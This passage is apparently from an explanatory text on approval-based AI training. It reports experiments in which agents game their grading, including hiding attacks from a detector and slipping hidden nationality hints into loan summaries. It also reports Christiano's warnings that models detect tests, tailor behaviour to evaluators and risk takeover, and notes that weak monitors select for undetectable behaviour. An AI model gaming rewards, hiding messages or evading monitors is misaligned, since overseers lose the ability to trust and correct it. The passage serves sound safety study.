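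This weakens one of the main protections of approval, because the forecaster learns from whatever measure of success the developers use. Suppose an agent defends a computer network, and the only sign of success is a detector that reports attacks. Some of the agent's actions stop attacks, and others only keep the detector from reporting them. A forecaster trained on the detector's reports will learn that both kinds of action work and will approve both. A person who approves an action because it seemed to work before can make the same mistake.

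A *prediction market*, in which people bet on what will happen, has a similar weakness. In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained an agent to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality and then to decide on the loan from the summary. Ordinary training taught it to slip hidden hints about nationality into the summary, which raised its score. The researchers point out that traders betting on the score might notice the hints and correctly predict success. But they would have no reason to tell the evaluator why, so she would approve a summary she would have rejected if she had understood it.

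The forecaster therefore has to predict the things people care about, including how the agent gets its results, as well as the score. The evaluator could also ask the agent to justify its action, which might help her see the value of an unfamiliar plan. But Farquhar and colleagues warn that this gives the agent another way to win approval in a single step, by writing a convincing explanation for a bad action.

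### Christiano's warning in 2026

Christiano returned to the problem of ratings in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his concern that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no longer stop them.

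He also said that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them, and already adjust their behaviour to what they predict the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A system that can predict its evaluator's forecast can search for actions that she will overestimate, so her errors do more damage than the random noise in the grid world.

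Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control an AI system far more capable than they are.

Training an agent with an improved forecaster can also make the forecaster less useful for checking that agent. Farquhar and colleagues compare ordinary training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behaviour that survives is what the monitor can't detect. Developers who use a forecaster to supply approval therefore need a separate check that plays no part in the agent's training.
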